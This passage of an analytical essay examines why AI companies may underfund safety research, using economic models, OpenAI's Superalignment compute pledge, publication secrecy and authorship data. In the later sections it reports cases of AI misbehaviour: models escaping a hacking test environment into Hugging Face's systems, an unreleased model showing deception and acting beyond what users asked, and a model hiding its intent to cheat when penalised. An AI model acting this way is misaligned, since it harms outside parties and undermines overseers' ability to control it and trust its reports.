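(1 − *p*)(*pA* + (1 − *p*)*B*)

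Consider a firm that does no investigation and moves 1% of its resources into it. Its chance of success falls by one percentage point, which costs it 1% of *B*. Its chance of revealing the harm rises by one point, which is worth 1% of *A* − *B*. The move pays only if *A* − *B* is greater than *B*, or in other words if *A* is more than twice *B*. To find the best *p* beyond that point, take the slope of expected profit, *A* − 2*B* − 2*p*(*A* − *B*), and set it to zero:

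*p* = (*A* − 2*B*) / (2(*A* − *B*))

If *A* = 100 and *B* = 20, then *p* = 60/160 = 0.375. The firm spends 37.5% of its resources on investigation and expects a profit of 31.25, compared with 20 if it investigated nothing. If *A* = 100 and *B* = 80, the formula gives a negative number, so the best choice is *p* = 0 and the firm expects a profit of 80. Spending even a tenth of its resources on investigation would reduce that to 73.8. The firm would still earn more from a product whose harm everyone knew about, but the gain is too small to make up for the lower chance of success.

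This matches the general conditions that Figueroa and colleagues prove (they use the letters *A* and *B* for other quantities). In their result, a firm investigates nothing if *A* − *B* is at most *f*(1) × *B*, where *f* is the slope of *F*. For *F*(*x*) = *x* the slope is 1, which gives the same threshold of twice *B*. Otherwise the best *p* satisfies

*F*(1 − *p*)/*f*(1 − *p*) + 1 − *p* = *A*/(*A* − *B*)

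The left side becomes 2(1 − *p*), and solving for *p* gives the formula above. The proof also requires *F*(*x*)/*f*(*x*) + *x* to rise with *x*, which it does here because it equals 2*x*.

The slope *f*(1) measures how much the last bit of development resources matters. The firm investigates only when *A* is more than four times *B* if the slope is 3, but more than 1.2 times *B* is enough if the slope is 0.2. A company that believes its next model's success depends on its last few thousand chips will therefore do less safety research than one with resources to spare, even if both face the same regulator.

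### Fines and bans

In this model, a company can earn more once the public knows how harmful its product is, but only because the product could be banned if the public didn't know.

If the regulator allows products whose harm nobody has established, ignorance is at least as profitable as knowledge (*B* is at least as large as *A*), so the firm investigates nothing. If the regulator instead always investigates and bans the product when it finds no answer, a firm that launches in ignorance earns *A* only if the regulator discovers the harm. *B* is then *A* multiplied by the regulator's chance of success. Under this rule, the cases above with *B* = 20 and *B* = 80 correspond to regulators that succeed 20% and 80% of the time. The company therefore has less reason to look for harm when the regulator is better at finding it.

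Fines also discourage companies from investigating their own products. A regulator in this model can impose a fine only with proof of harm, so a company that finds harm in its product supplies the evidence against itself. Figueroa and colleagues show that any combination of fines, bans and budgets that makes the regulator's decisions efficient leaves the company with no reason to investigate. If the expected harm is moderate, the efficient regulator doesn't ban the product without proof, so finding harm only exposes the company to fines. If the expected harm is large, the regulator does ban the product without proof, but the fines needed to make the regulator investigate properly take all the company's profit, so the company gains nothing by avoiding the ban.

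Making the regulator less efficient, by limiting its budget and fines and letting it ban products without proof, can get companies to investigate. This can work only if the expected harm exceeds the product's benefit to consumers, and even then it may not be worth it. In the paper's numerical examples, the product is worth 1 to consumers and 1 to the firm. For expected harms from 1.22 to 1.49, a planner who controlled everything would have the firm spend 34–40% of its resources on investigation, but under the best achievable rules the firm spends nothing. For expected harms of 1.65 or more, the best rules allow bans without proof and keep average fines below profits, and the firm spends 38–46%.

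These results depend on restrictive assumptions: that the firm can't easily modify its product, that the results of its investigation automatically become public, and that investigation reveals harm without reducing it. Tobacco fits these assumptions better than a language model does. An AI company that finds a fault can often retrain its model, which makes early knowledge more valuable than it is in the economic model. The company can also keep a bad result to itself, a possibility that Figueroa and colleagues leave for future work. The economic model applies better to research that looks for hazards than to research that fixes them.

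### Competition can raise the total and lower the share

Now suppose two firms compete for one market. Each needs a breakthrough, and if both have one, the firm with the higher score wins the market. A firm's score is its development spending plus a random shock. Either firm's investigation can reveal the harm for both. Figueroa and colleagues prove that each firm then investigates less than a monopolist would, because taking resources from development also makes a firm more likely to lose to its rival.

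The total can still go up because two firms are investigating instead of one. In the numerical example, a monopolist spends 47.5% of its resources on investigation, which is also its chance of revealing the harm. The table shows the results for two firms as chance plays a larger part in deciding the winner (*σ* is the spread of the difference between the two shocks).

| *σ* | Share each firm spends on investigation | Chance that at least one reveals the harm |
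|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 18.1% | 32.9% |
| 1.50 | 26.9% | 46.6% |
| 1.75 | 29.2% | 49.9% |
| 2.00 | 30.8% | 52.1% |

If development spending almost entirely determines which firm wins, neither firm investigates at all. If luck matters more, each can divert some resources to investigation, and once *σ* reaches 1.75, the two together are more likely than a monopolist to reveal the harm. Their total investigation may even exceed the efficient amount.

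Even at *σ* = 2, however, investigation takes only 30.8% of the industry's resources, compared with 47.5% under monopoly (middle column). Competition can increase the amount of safety research while reducing its share of all research, so whether competition appears to help safety research may depend on whether one counts safety papers or calculates their share.

### Business customers

Many AI companies sell their models to other businesses, which lose money when the models misbehave. Tsoy studies this case. Suppose several competing travel agencies use the same language model in their customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The agencies will therefore pay more for a safer model, which gives the provider a reason to invest in safety even though the provider suffers no damage.

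In Tsoy's model, the provider and the agencies can both reduce accidents by collecting data for safety training. The agencies generally invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each hopes to take business from the others. The provider may underinvest, because it pays the full cost of its safety work but has to bargain with each agency for a share of the benefit.

The shortfall can be large. Suppose the agencies pay a subscription and also do some safety training themselves, the provider gets half the gains from bargaining, and 10,000 of its general-purpose examples help an agency only as much as 100 of the agency's own. Tsoy's formulas then imply that the provider invests a quarter of what would be best for the industry. The agencies would gain by jointly paying for more, but separate negotiations don't produce that result.

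Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and deals with everyday errors that more training data can reduce. Commercial pressure clearly encourages investment in reducing these errors, though the provider's customers make part of that investment. A customer such as an agency that improves its own chatbot is unlikely to publish a paper about it.

Safety research may have other commercial returns. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Attention and Firm Innovation*, Xiong (2025) found, using data covering 2,670 firm-years, that companies which pay more attention to responsible AI later obtain more patents, and more influential ones. Xiong suggests that these companies invest more in skilled AI staff and run less risk in their innovation. However, the study measured attention rather than research, and well-managed companies might simply pay more attention to responsible AI and also obtain more patents.

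### Bad press, lawsuits and regulation

For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024), Wang, Datta and Dickerson interviewed 16 people from 13 companies about what had made their employers take responsible AI seriously. All 16 mentioned the fear of bad publicity, which had much more effect than good publicity. Several kept lists of other companies' failures to show to their managers, and one called this the most effective thing they had done.

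Fear of bad press can also lead companies to hide their research. One participant's company worked on responsible AI but wouldn't discuss the work or release anything that would reveal it, in case critics found fault with it. If many companies behave this way, publication counts understate how much research companies do because they worry about their reputation. The interviews also suggest that this worry has limited influence. Generative AI made more people aware of possible harms, but one participant said that it gave the commercial side of the company even more momentum.

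Liability law should solve the externality problem by making companies pay for harm to outsiders, but somebody has to prove who caused the harm. Askell and colleagues note that this is difficult when the damage is spread out, such as a general loss of trust in online information. They also describe uncertainty about who is liable when an autonomous system fails. However, participants told Wang and colleagues that companies worried even about suits with little merit, because a court could force them to hand over embarrassing documents.

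Regulation can require safety work directly, but Askell and colleagues list obstacles including regulators who can't measure the risks, companies that can move abroad, and rules that arrive too late. Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard never reduces safety investment in the supply-chain model, although a very strict one can drive the provider out of the market.

Higher fines for accidents increase safety investment in Tsoy's model, while fines discourage it in the model by Figueroa and colleagues, because the firms are paying for different things. Tsoy's firms pay for training that prevents accidents and so avoids fines. The firms in the other model pay for an investigation that can only establish how harmful the product is, which exposes them to fines. If each model is right about its own case, liability will push companies towards fixing faults they already know about and away from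 looking for new ones.

### Staff who want safety work

AI researchers are scarce, and many of them care about how companies use their work. Ahmed and Jia argue that this gives researchers bargaining power. They used patents and job advertisements to identify 8,734 companies active in AI, and research assistants searched the web for each company's published principles on responsible AI. Only 125 companies, or 1.4%, had any.

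Companies that advertised more AI jobs requiring a PhD were more likely to have principles, with 22% higher odds for each one-unit rise in the measure of this demand. The link came from demand for scientists in deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, where talent was scarcest. Demand for other AI scientists had no clear link. The odds were also 28% higher for each one-unit rise in joint papers with universities, and 19% higher for companies that hired from universities strong in responsible AI research, though the statistical evidence for the hiring result was weaker.

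The results are consistent with the bargaining explanation but don't prove it. A company that does a lot of AI research might instead adopt principles because it understands the risks better. Ahmed and Jia reply that AI patents didn't predict adoption, and that demand for deep-learning scientists still did after they accounted for the company's research. But their regressions use only 496 observations, far fewer than the list of companies suggests.

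They also measure principles rather than research. A company can publish a page of principles in a week, and the texts they collected were very similar. This leaves open whether staff pressure also moves money and people. A scarcity of researchers could even work against safety research, since it is expensive to take someone every rival wants to hire off a profitable product.

### Which research should go short

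Put together, these arguments predict a very uneven pattern.

| Kind of safety research | Main incentives for a company | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Making a model follow instructions and avoid offensive or false answers | Users notice, and failures make the news | Well funded |
| Making a model reliable in a particular business | Customers pay for it | Funded, but partly by the customers and seldom published |
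| Tests that a regulator or large customer requires before release | No sale without them | Funded up to the requirement |
| Searching for unknown harms in products already on sale | Findings can bring fines, lawsuits and bad press | Underfunded or unpublished |
| Harms that are diffuse or fall on people who aren't customers | Hard to trace, so little cost to the company | Underfunded |
| Basic research with no clear use in a product | Rivals gain as much as the company that paid | Underfunded |
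| Preventing rare catastrophes | Damage could exceed everything the company owns | Underfunded relative to the stakes |

Some research falls into more than one row. Work on controlling highly capable AI systems might prevent a catastrophe and might also make an AI agent obey its user more reliably, which customers will pay for. A company could fund such work generously until the work stopped improving the product. Delaney and colleagues rate these incentives topic by topic, which allows a finer comparison with what companies publish.

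Going by the table, the profit explanation would be weaker if companies spent a lot of money on basic safety research with no commercial use, because something other than profit would have to be driving them. It would also be weaker if university researchers, who have no AI product to sell, neglected the same topics to the same degree. In that case, the cause would probably be the difficulty of the research or the supply of people able to do it.

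## Money, staff and permission to publish inside AI companies

If companies underfund safety research because it earns them too little, they should most neglect research on AI systems that don't exist yet, because it can't improve their current products. OpenAI is the best-documented test case. In July 2023 it publicly promised a fifth of its computing power to such research, and people familiar with the work later told journalists what happened to that promise.

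### The terms of the 20% pledge

OpenAI made the promise when it announced a new team, Superalignment, which was to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The team's leaders were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. They wanted to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human, then use large amounts of compute to have it work on controlling more capable systems. They planned to test their methods by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether the methods detected the worst faults. Such experiments need many chips as well as good researchers.

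In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligent AI. The 20% therefore applied only to compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI called the new team its main bet but expected many other teams to contribute. It also said the team's work would add to existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safer and to deal with misuse, bias and disinformation.

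Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team itself didn't know how to calculate the 20%. A person familiar with the team's work told him that the promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1–2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

These readings differ greatly for a fast-growing company. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 came to 100 units a year, and that its actual compute over the four years was 100, 200, 400 and 800 units, or 1,500 in total. At 20% of the original 100 units each year, research on superintelligence would get 80 units, about 5% of the total. At 5% each year, it would get 20 units, or 1.3%. In that case, OpenAI could have kept its promise while spending almost 99% of its compute on other things. If OpenAI could deliver most of the compute in the fourth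 year, nobody could show that it had broken the promise until the summer of 2027.

### What the team received

Kahn spoke to six people familiar with the team, and all said it never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between. These sources said senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. The team still published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

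Tech Brew cites a more precise figure from a *New Yorker* investigation, which put the team's allocation at about 1–2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. In the illustration above, 1–2% of all compute would be about enough to meet the weakest reading of the pledge.

The shortage fits the profit explanation, but Kahn's sources also described a political cause. In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman soon returned, and Sutskever never went back to work there. The team had lost the only member with enough influence to get it compute, and five sources said its problems then got worse. Another source said the shortage had been there from the start. If so, the boardroom fight can't be the whole cause, because the team lacked compute even while Sutskever led it and still had his influence.

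A general shortage of chips could have had the same effect. Kahn's reporting doesn't rule this out, because the sources spoke only about this team and not about how often OpenAI refused requests from others.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it and moved the remaining 25 or so members to other work. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

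### OpenAI's reply

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike by arguing for more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was then developing, and less on theoretical ways to make future models safe. This is a disagreement about research, and people can take Altman and Brockman's side for reasons other than profit. But their approach also favours the kind of safety work that helps a company release its next product.

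Five US senators then wrote to OpenAI about its safety practices. The first question in their letter, published by the US Senate (2024), was whether the company would honour its promise of 20%. OpenAI replied on 31 July 2024 that it would, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). But it also wrote that the pledge had always covered safety work across the whole company, not just one team.

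| | Which compute | Which work | Over what period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, July 2023 | Secured by July 2023 | Superintelligence alignment | Four years |
| The senators' question, 2024 | OpenAI's computing resources | Research on AI safety | Not stated |
| OpenAI's letter, July 2024 | Secured by July 2023 | AI safety across the company | Several years |

OpenAI was right that it never promised the compute to a single team, but in 2023 it promised it to superintelligence alignment and described its other safety work as separate. By 2024 all of its safety work counted towards the same 20%, which makes the promise much easier to keep, especially if OpenAI counts training with human feedback as safety work. Around the same time, Altman restated the pledge as at least 20% of the company's computing resources for safety measures, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government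 early access to new frontier AI models*.

So the episode supports the profit explanation for the research that profit motives should hurt most. It is much weaker evidence about OpenAI's safety work as a whole, which may have received far more compute than the Superalignment team did.

### Teams that shrank and teams that grew

Closing a team doesn't necessarily end its research. OpenAI moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research arm, as Goldman (2024) noted when reporting Leike's resignation. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes argued for this arrangement but accepted that critics had good reason to doubt it. Safety researchers who work alongside the people building a model may find it easier to influence the design, but they lose their own budget and a leader whose job is to defend it.

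Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as a person, had left. In 2026, OpenAI also lost its head of ethics and several senior alignment researchers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

People who resign from one company often do the same work at another. Leike moved to Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had led safety work at OpenAI. Such moves hurt the company that loses the researcher but don't change the number of safety researchers, and they may increase the amount of research if the new employer provides more compute.

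Other companies have both cut and added staff. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023, but said it had increased the number of people responsible for AI principles elsewhere in the company. Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team reported in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. This growth raised safety's share of the company's research only if the other research teams grew more slowly.

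Teams of this size can hardly affect the worldwide safety share in any case. The reconstruction from ETO's data gives about 9,100 safety articles out of 287,000 AI articles for 2022. If the 25 members of Superalignment had each produced two extra papers that year, those 50 papers would have raised the share by less than 0.02 percentage points. But the three leading machine-learning conferences accepted only 101 safety papers in 2023, and 50 more would have raised safety's share there from 1.5% to 2.3%. A company's decision about one team can therefore matter a great deal for research on frontier systems without noticeably changing the worldwide share.

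### Safety's share of the budget

The 25 academics, including Yoshua Bengio, who put safety at 1–3% of AI papers in 2024 also asked major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. OpenAI's pledge would have fallen short of that share even on the most generous reading.

The comparison is rough because the academics asked for a share of money, while OpenAI promised a share of compute. The share of a company's staff who work on safety is a third measure. For example, a hypothetical company might spend $10 billion a year on research, with $8 billion going to compute and $2 billion to staff. A fifth of its staff might work on safety but use only 2% of the compute, because many of their experiments run on small models.

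| Measure | Safety | Total | Safety's share | Other spending per dollar of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | $400 million | $2 billion | 20% | $4 |
| Compute | $160 million | $8 billion | 2% | $49 |
| All research | $560 million | $10 billion | 5.6% | $17 |

The company could truthfully advertise that one in five of its researchers works on safety, even though it uses 49 times as much compute for other work. Anyone who quotes a ratio of capabilities to safety spending should therefore state what each figure includes. Some comparisons set charitable grants for safety against the whole industry's investment in AI. These leave out safety work inside companies but count data centres that mostly serve customers as capabilities spending. The resulting ratios can reach thousands to one, but they are a poor measure of how a company divides its research budget.

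In August 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that a new system for monitoring its models uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored (inference means running a model rather than training it). This figure is separate from the company's earlier promise. The system checks a model's internal activity at every word or part of a word it produces, and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute. OpenAI requires the system for all evaluations and reinforcement learning in which its more capable models can use tools.

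The Next Web noted that OpenAI didn't say what share of its total compute goes to monitored inference. The monitoring system would add 2% to OpenAI's compute use if that share is a tenth, and 10% if it is half. Most of the added compute runs safeguards, which isn't research, so a company could spend billions of dollars a year on monitoring without publishing a paper about it.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both moving toward stock market listings, according to The Next Web, and listed companies have to disclose more about their finances. But American accounting rules require companies to disclose their total spending on research and development, not how much of it goes to safety.

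In an outside assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety, which concerns the control of systems that could threaten humanity's survival, and six got an F. The average grade was 0.4 on a scale where an A is worth 4. The average for information sharing was 1.6, and the best company got a B+. The grades rest largely on public policies, published research and company disclosures, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), and four of the nine companies didn't answer the institute's survey. A company that did a lot of safety research in secret would therefore get a lower grade than its work deserved.

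These grades fit the pattern in OpenAI's compute, because companies do worst on the dangers furthest from their current products. They don't measure how much any company spends.

### When a safety problem stops a release

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 show that poor safety can also cost a company money. In July, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped the test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. On 7 August, OpenAI found signs that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the highest cyberattack risk level in the company's safety rules.

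OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened security and expanded monitoring. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI said the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave safety and alignment work priority in moving to the new systems, so for a time this work came ahead of capabilities research in access to resources.

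OpenAI's next decision was to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October after releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. The new model was supposed to be much better at completing tasks without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it wouldn't release the model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked of it without checking back for further directions.

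A rule like this makes the return to safety research look much more like the return to capabilities research, because a company can't sell its model until the safety work is done. If each month of delay costs the company $500 million in lost sales, a method that fixes the fault two weeks sooner is worth about $250 million, and the company keeps that gain even if it publishes the method afterwards.

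But the gain goes only to research that helps a model pass the test. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults would have annoyed paying customers, who don't want an AI agent to lie to them or use their apps without permission. If the incentive argument is right, companies will fund work on such faults. The August pause is a better counterexample, because the danger was partly to outsiders. But a break-in at another company had exposed OpenAI to bad publicity and possible legal trouble before it acted.

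OpenAI also sets its own standard and can lower it. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought the August effort looked genuine but said its strength would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify. Competitors did not have to wait. Days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic argued in a risk report that its own safeguards made slowing down unnecessary.

Neither decision can explain why safety's share of conference papers has risen since 2023, because researchers submitted all of those papers before the summer of 2026. But the decisions do show how a profit-seeking company might want more safety research as its systems act more independently and their faults become more expensive.

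### Permission to publish

Company-funded research affects the safety share only if the company lets its researchers publish it. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of papers and introduced a six-month delay for generative AI papers it considered strategic. Semafor had reported a year earlier that large technology companies were publishing less. Stanford HAI found that companies' transparency about their foundation models, the large general models that other products run on, improved in 2024 but declined in 2025.

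There are good reasons to hold back some safety research. A paper that explains how to get round a model's safeguards is useful to attackers, at least until the company has fixed the problem. A detailed description of a monitoring system could help people evade it, and could help models do so if the paper ends up in their training data. When a fault involves another company, as with Hugging Face, that company needs time to repair its systems. Most of these reasons justify delaying a paper or removing some details, but they rarely justify withholding a paper permanently.

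Counts of conference papers leave out some of what companies do publish, such as OpenAI's post on its monitoring system and Anthropic's risk report.

Secrecy changes safety's share of published papers only if companies hide one kind of research more than the other. Suppose a company does enough research for *S* safety papers and *C* other papers, and publishes a fraction *p* of the safety papers and a fraction *q* of the rest. The ratio of safety papers to other papers in public is

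(*S* / *C*) × (*p* / *q*)

If a company writes 5 safety papers and 95 others, safety's true share of its research papers is 5%. If it publishes half of each group, safety's share of its published papers is also 5%. If it publishes 60% of the safety papers and 20% of the others, the public record contains 3 safety papers and 19 others, so the published share is 14%. If it instead publishes 20% of the safety papers and 60% of the others, the published share is below 2%.

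When a company withholds papers, the safety share of its published research can change even if the research itself does not. If 5% of a company's papers are about safety and it stops publishing half of the rest, the safety share of its published papers rises from 5% to about 10%.

Secrecy about capabilities research may have added a little to the rise in safety's share of papers at the main conferences, but it can't have caused most of it. Safety papers made up 1.5% of the total in 2023 and 6.1% in 2025. Counting withheld papers would bring the 2025 share back down to 1.5% only if companies had withheld about 36,500 non-safety papers good enough for these conferences, three times as many papers as the conferences accepted that year.

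Hidden safety research could make more of a difference to the level of safety's share. About 530 more safety papers in 2025 would have raised the share from 6.1% to 10%. A team of Superalignment's size, writing two papers per person each year, would produce 50 a year. So for hidden research to bring the share to even 10%, companies would need more than ten such teams that published nothing.

Companies probably hide more capabilities research than safety research, because capabilities findings are worth more to rivals. Google DeepMind's reported delay was for papers it considered strategic. OpenAI said in 2023 that it planned to share Superalignment's results broadly and that helping to align other companies' models was an important part of its work. It has also published unflattering results, reporting in 2025 that penalising a model when its written reasoning reveals a plan to cheat doesn't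 stop all the cheating and can lead the model to hide its intent.

Safety research that makes the company look bad is more likely to stay hidden. One company in the interviews by Wang and colleagues hid all its responsible AI work because it feared criticism. Until 2024, OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. This was partly why Kahn's sources spoke anonymously. Altman said that the company had never enforced the clause and that he hadn't known about it. OpenAI later told the senators that it would enforce non-disparagement agreements only where both sides had agreed to them.

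Safety therefore likely makes up a larger share of a company's published papers than of all its research, and those papers likely cover methods that work more than hazards in the company's own products.

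## How companies came to dominate AI research

The effect of companies' priorities on safety's share of AI research depends on how many papers companies write and how much they influence other researchers through computing power, jobs, grants and reputation. Companies overwhelmingly dominate some of these measures and are a minority on others.

### Computing power and large models

Companies built 11% of the biggest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021, according to a 2023 *Science* article by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, which MIT Sloan summarised. Deep learning improves with more data and computing power, and both are expensive. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* attributes companies' lead to data, computing power and skilled staff.

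In 2021, companies' image-recognition models averaged 29 times as many parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) as universities' models. Thompson's team used parameters as a stand-in for computing power. On Canada's national research computing platform, academics' demand for graphics processors, the usual chips for AI, had grown 25-fold since 2013, and the platform could meet only a fifth of it. US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, while companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion. The company figure covers AI spending in general, so it exaggerates the gap in research money, but the gap is still large.

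Companies have kept this lead. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, companies built 87, or 92%, and universities working alone built one. The list comes from the research group Epoch AI, which chooses models that advance the state of the art, attract many citations or have historical importance. These criteria favour expensive models, so the list is weak evidence about the many small models in university laboratories. But *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) found that companies were responsible for almost all of the most expensive training runs.

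### Hiring and authorship

The share of new AI PhDs in North America who went to companies rose from about 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. That is high for a science but ordinary for engineering. AI PhDs were still less likely than engineering PhDs to join a company, though Thompson's team expected AI to pass the engineering average soon. By 2020, companies were also hiring eight times as many AI faculty away from universities as in 2006.

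Authorship has shifted toward companies less than hiring has. At leading AI conferences, the share of papers with at least one company author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. In the wider literature, Stanford HAI attributes only 11.5% of AI publications in computer science in 2024 to industry and 68.1% to universities, with most of the rest from government and non-profit institutions. In the United States, industry's share is about a quarter.

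These figures probably miss some company research. Stanford HAI uses OpenAlex, where *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found no papers from Anthropic. But *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2020) found a similar pattern in papers on arXiv. It counted each organisation once for every paper it took part in. Companies made up about 10% of these participations in AI, roughly ten times their share in other subjects.

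The 15 most active companies had authors on about a quarter of arXiv's AI papers between 2015 and 2019, but on slightly under a fifth in early 2020. Their share fell because everyone else's output was growing faster, not because they had cut back. Universities also took part in 60% of the papers that involved a company, so company and university research overlap a great deal.

### Company money in university research

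Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, used funding acknowledgements to find research that companies paid for. They started with about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences in Scopus, a database of scientific publications. They collected 78,333 funder names from these papers and the ones linked to them by citations. They checked the more frequent funders by hand, matched the rest by software, and identified 3,136 names as companies.

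Industry-funded papers rose from under 2% of the total in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies may have moved some of their work from conferences to arXiv and their own websites. From 2018 to 2022, companies funded 10% of the papers, public and non-profit bodies funded 51%, and 39% listed no funder.

The 10% figure is best read as a minimum. Authors sometimes forget to mention a grant, and they may not mention free computing time. A paper written entirely by Google staff might acknowledge no funder and so count as unfunded. Scopus also lacked NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, so Gnewuch and Ruas had to substitute another conference.

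| Funder | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h5-index | "Highly cited" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 570 | 12% |
| Public and non-profit bodies | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 893 | 4% |
| None named | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 380 | 2% |

The percentages in the last column are the study's best-known result, but they're easy to misread because the citation threshold differs between groups. Each percentage is the group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. An h5-index of 570 means that 570 papers from the five-year period have at least 570 citations each. A company-funded paper therefore needed 570 citations to count as highly cited, while a publicly funded paper needed 893 and a paper with no named funder needed only 380. Larger groups tend to have higher thresholds, so the percentages are unfair to publicly funded research and understate how far company-funded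 papers are ahead of unfunded ones. The medians give a better comparison. The typical company-funded paper has about twice as many citations as the typical publicly funded one and almost nine times as many as the typical unfunded one.

A paper's funding is still a weak predictor of how often people will cite it. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, which they interpret as explaining 13.3% of the variation. But the share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, which is less than 2%.

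They also conclude that company-funded papers increasingly cite one another. The share of references that company-funded papers give to other company-funded papers is only 2 percentage points above the average for all three groups (company-funded, publicly funded and unfunded), or 3 points above the average for the other two. The tendency to cite papers from the same group is even stronger among publicly funded papers and unfunded papers.

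### Citations

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* compares five companies with six American universities, using papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. It divides credit for each paper and its citations among institutions according to their share of its authors. The companies received 119,845 citations and the universities 78,858, although the companies wrote fewer than half as many papers.

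| | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, including DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Meta | 64 | 12,584 | 196 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 | 32 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| **All five companies** | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| **All six universities** | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |

Google accounts for 58% of the companies' citations. The other four companies have about 50,000 citations combined, well below the universities' total, though they still average 90 per paper. Microsoft's average is barely higher than the University of Washington's 30. A few laboratories therefore account for most of the companies' lead. However, the data omit an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations. Including it would raise OpenAI's total by almost three quarters.

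Papers with a company author are cited more often than others, and only a small part of the difference comes from companies working on more popular topics. Klinger and colleagues found that arXiv papers with a company author had 26 citations on average, compared with 14 for the rest. After they adjusted for the year of publication and the number of institutions, company papers had about 2.5 times as many citations. Adjusting for topic as well reduced this to about 2.1 times. The rest of the difference has other causes, such as reputation, better resources or better research.

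More recently, however, companies' hold on the most-cited AI research seems to have weakened, while their hold on the leading models has not. Among the 100 most-cited AI publications of each year, Stanford HAI attributes 19 to industry for 2022 but only 6 for 2024. This may exaggerate the decline, because Stanford HAI counts joint papers with universities separately. Google alone had authors on seven of the 2024 papers, more than the whole industry category contains. The 2024 ranking may also change as citations accumulate.

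### Companies write few of the safety articles

The Emerging Technology Observatory's Almanac lists the ten companies with the most AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024. Microsoft, IBM, Amazon, Tencent and Meta are among them. Their counts add up as follows:

363 + 326 + 241 + 194 + 162 + 125 + 124 + 93 + 83 + 76 = 1,787

These companies account for about 3% of the roughly 56,000 safety articles worldwide. Their true share is lower, because the Almanac doesn't divide credit for joint articles. An article by a Microsoft researcher and a Meta researcher is counted twice in the sum, and an article written jointly with a university counts in full. Carnegie Mellon University, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences have 1,728 safety articles between them, counted in the same way.

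The total leaves out smaller contributors, but they can't raise the companies' share much, because no company outside the top ten can have more than 76 articles. Raising the companies' total to 10% of the world's safety articles would take at least 51 more companies with 76 each and no articles in common. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't in the top ten, perhaps because they publish much of their work on their own websites.

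Weighting the articles by citations increases the companies' share. The ten companies' safety articles average about 97 citations each, or about 173,000 in total. If safety articles worldwide averaged 33 citations, as they did for 2017 to 2022, the companies would have about 9% of all citations to safety articles. That is three times their share of the articles, but far less than half.

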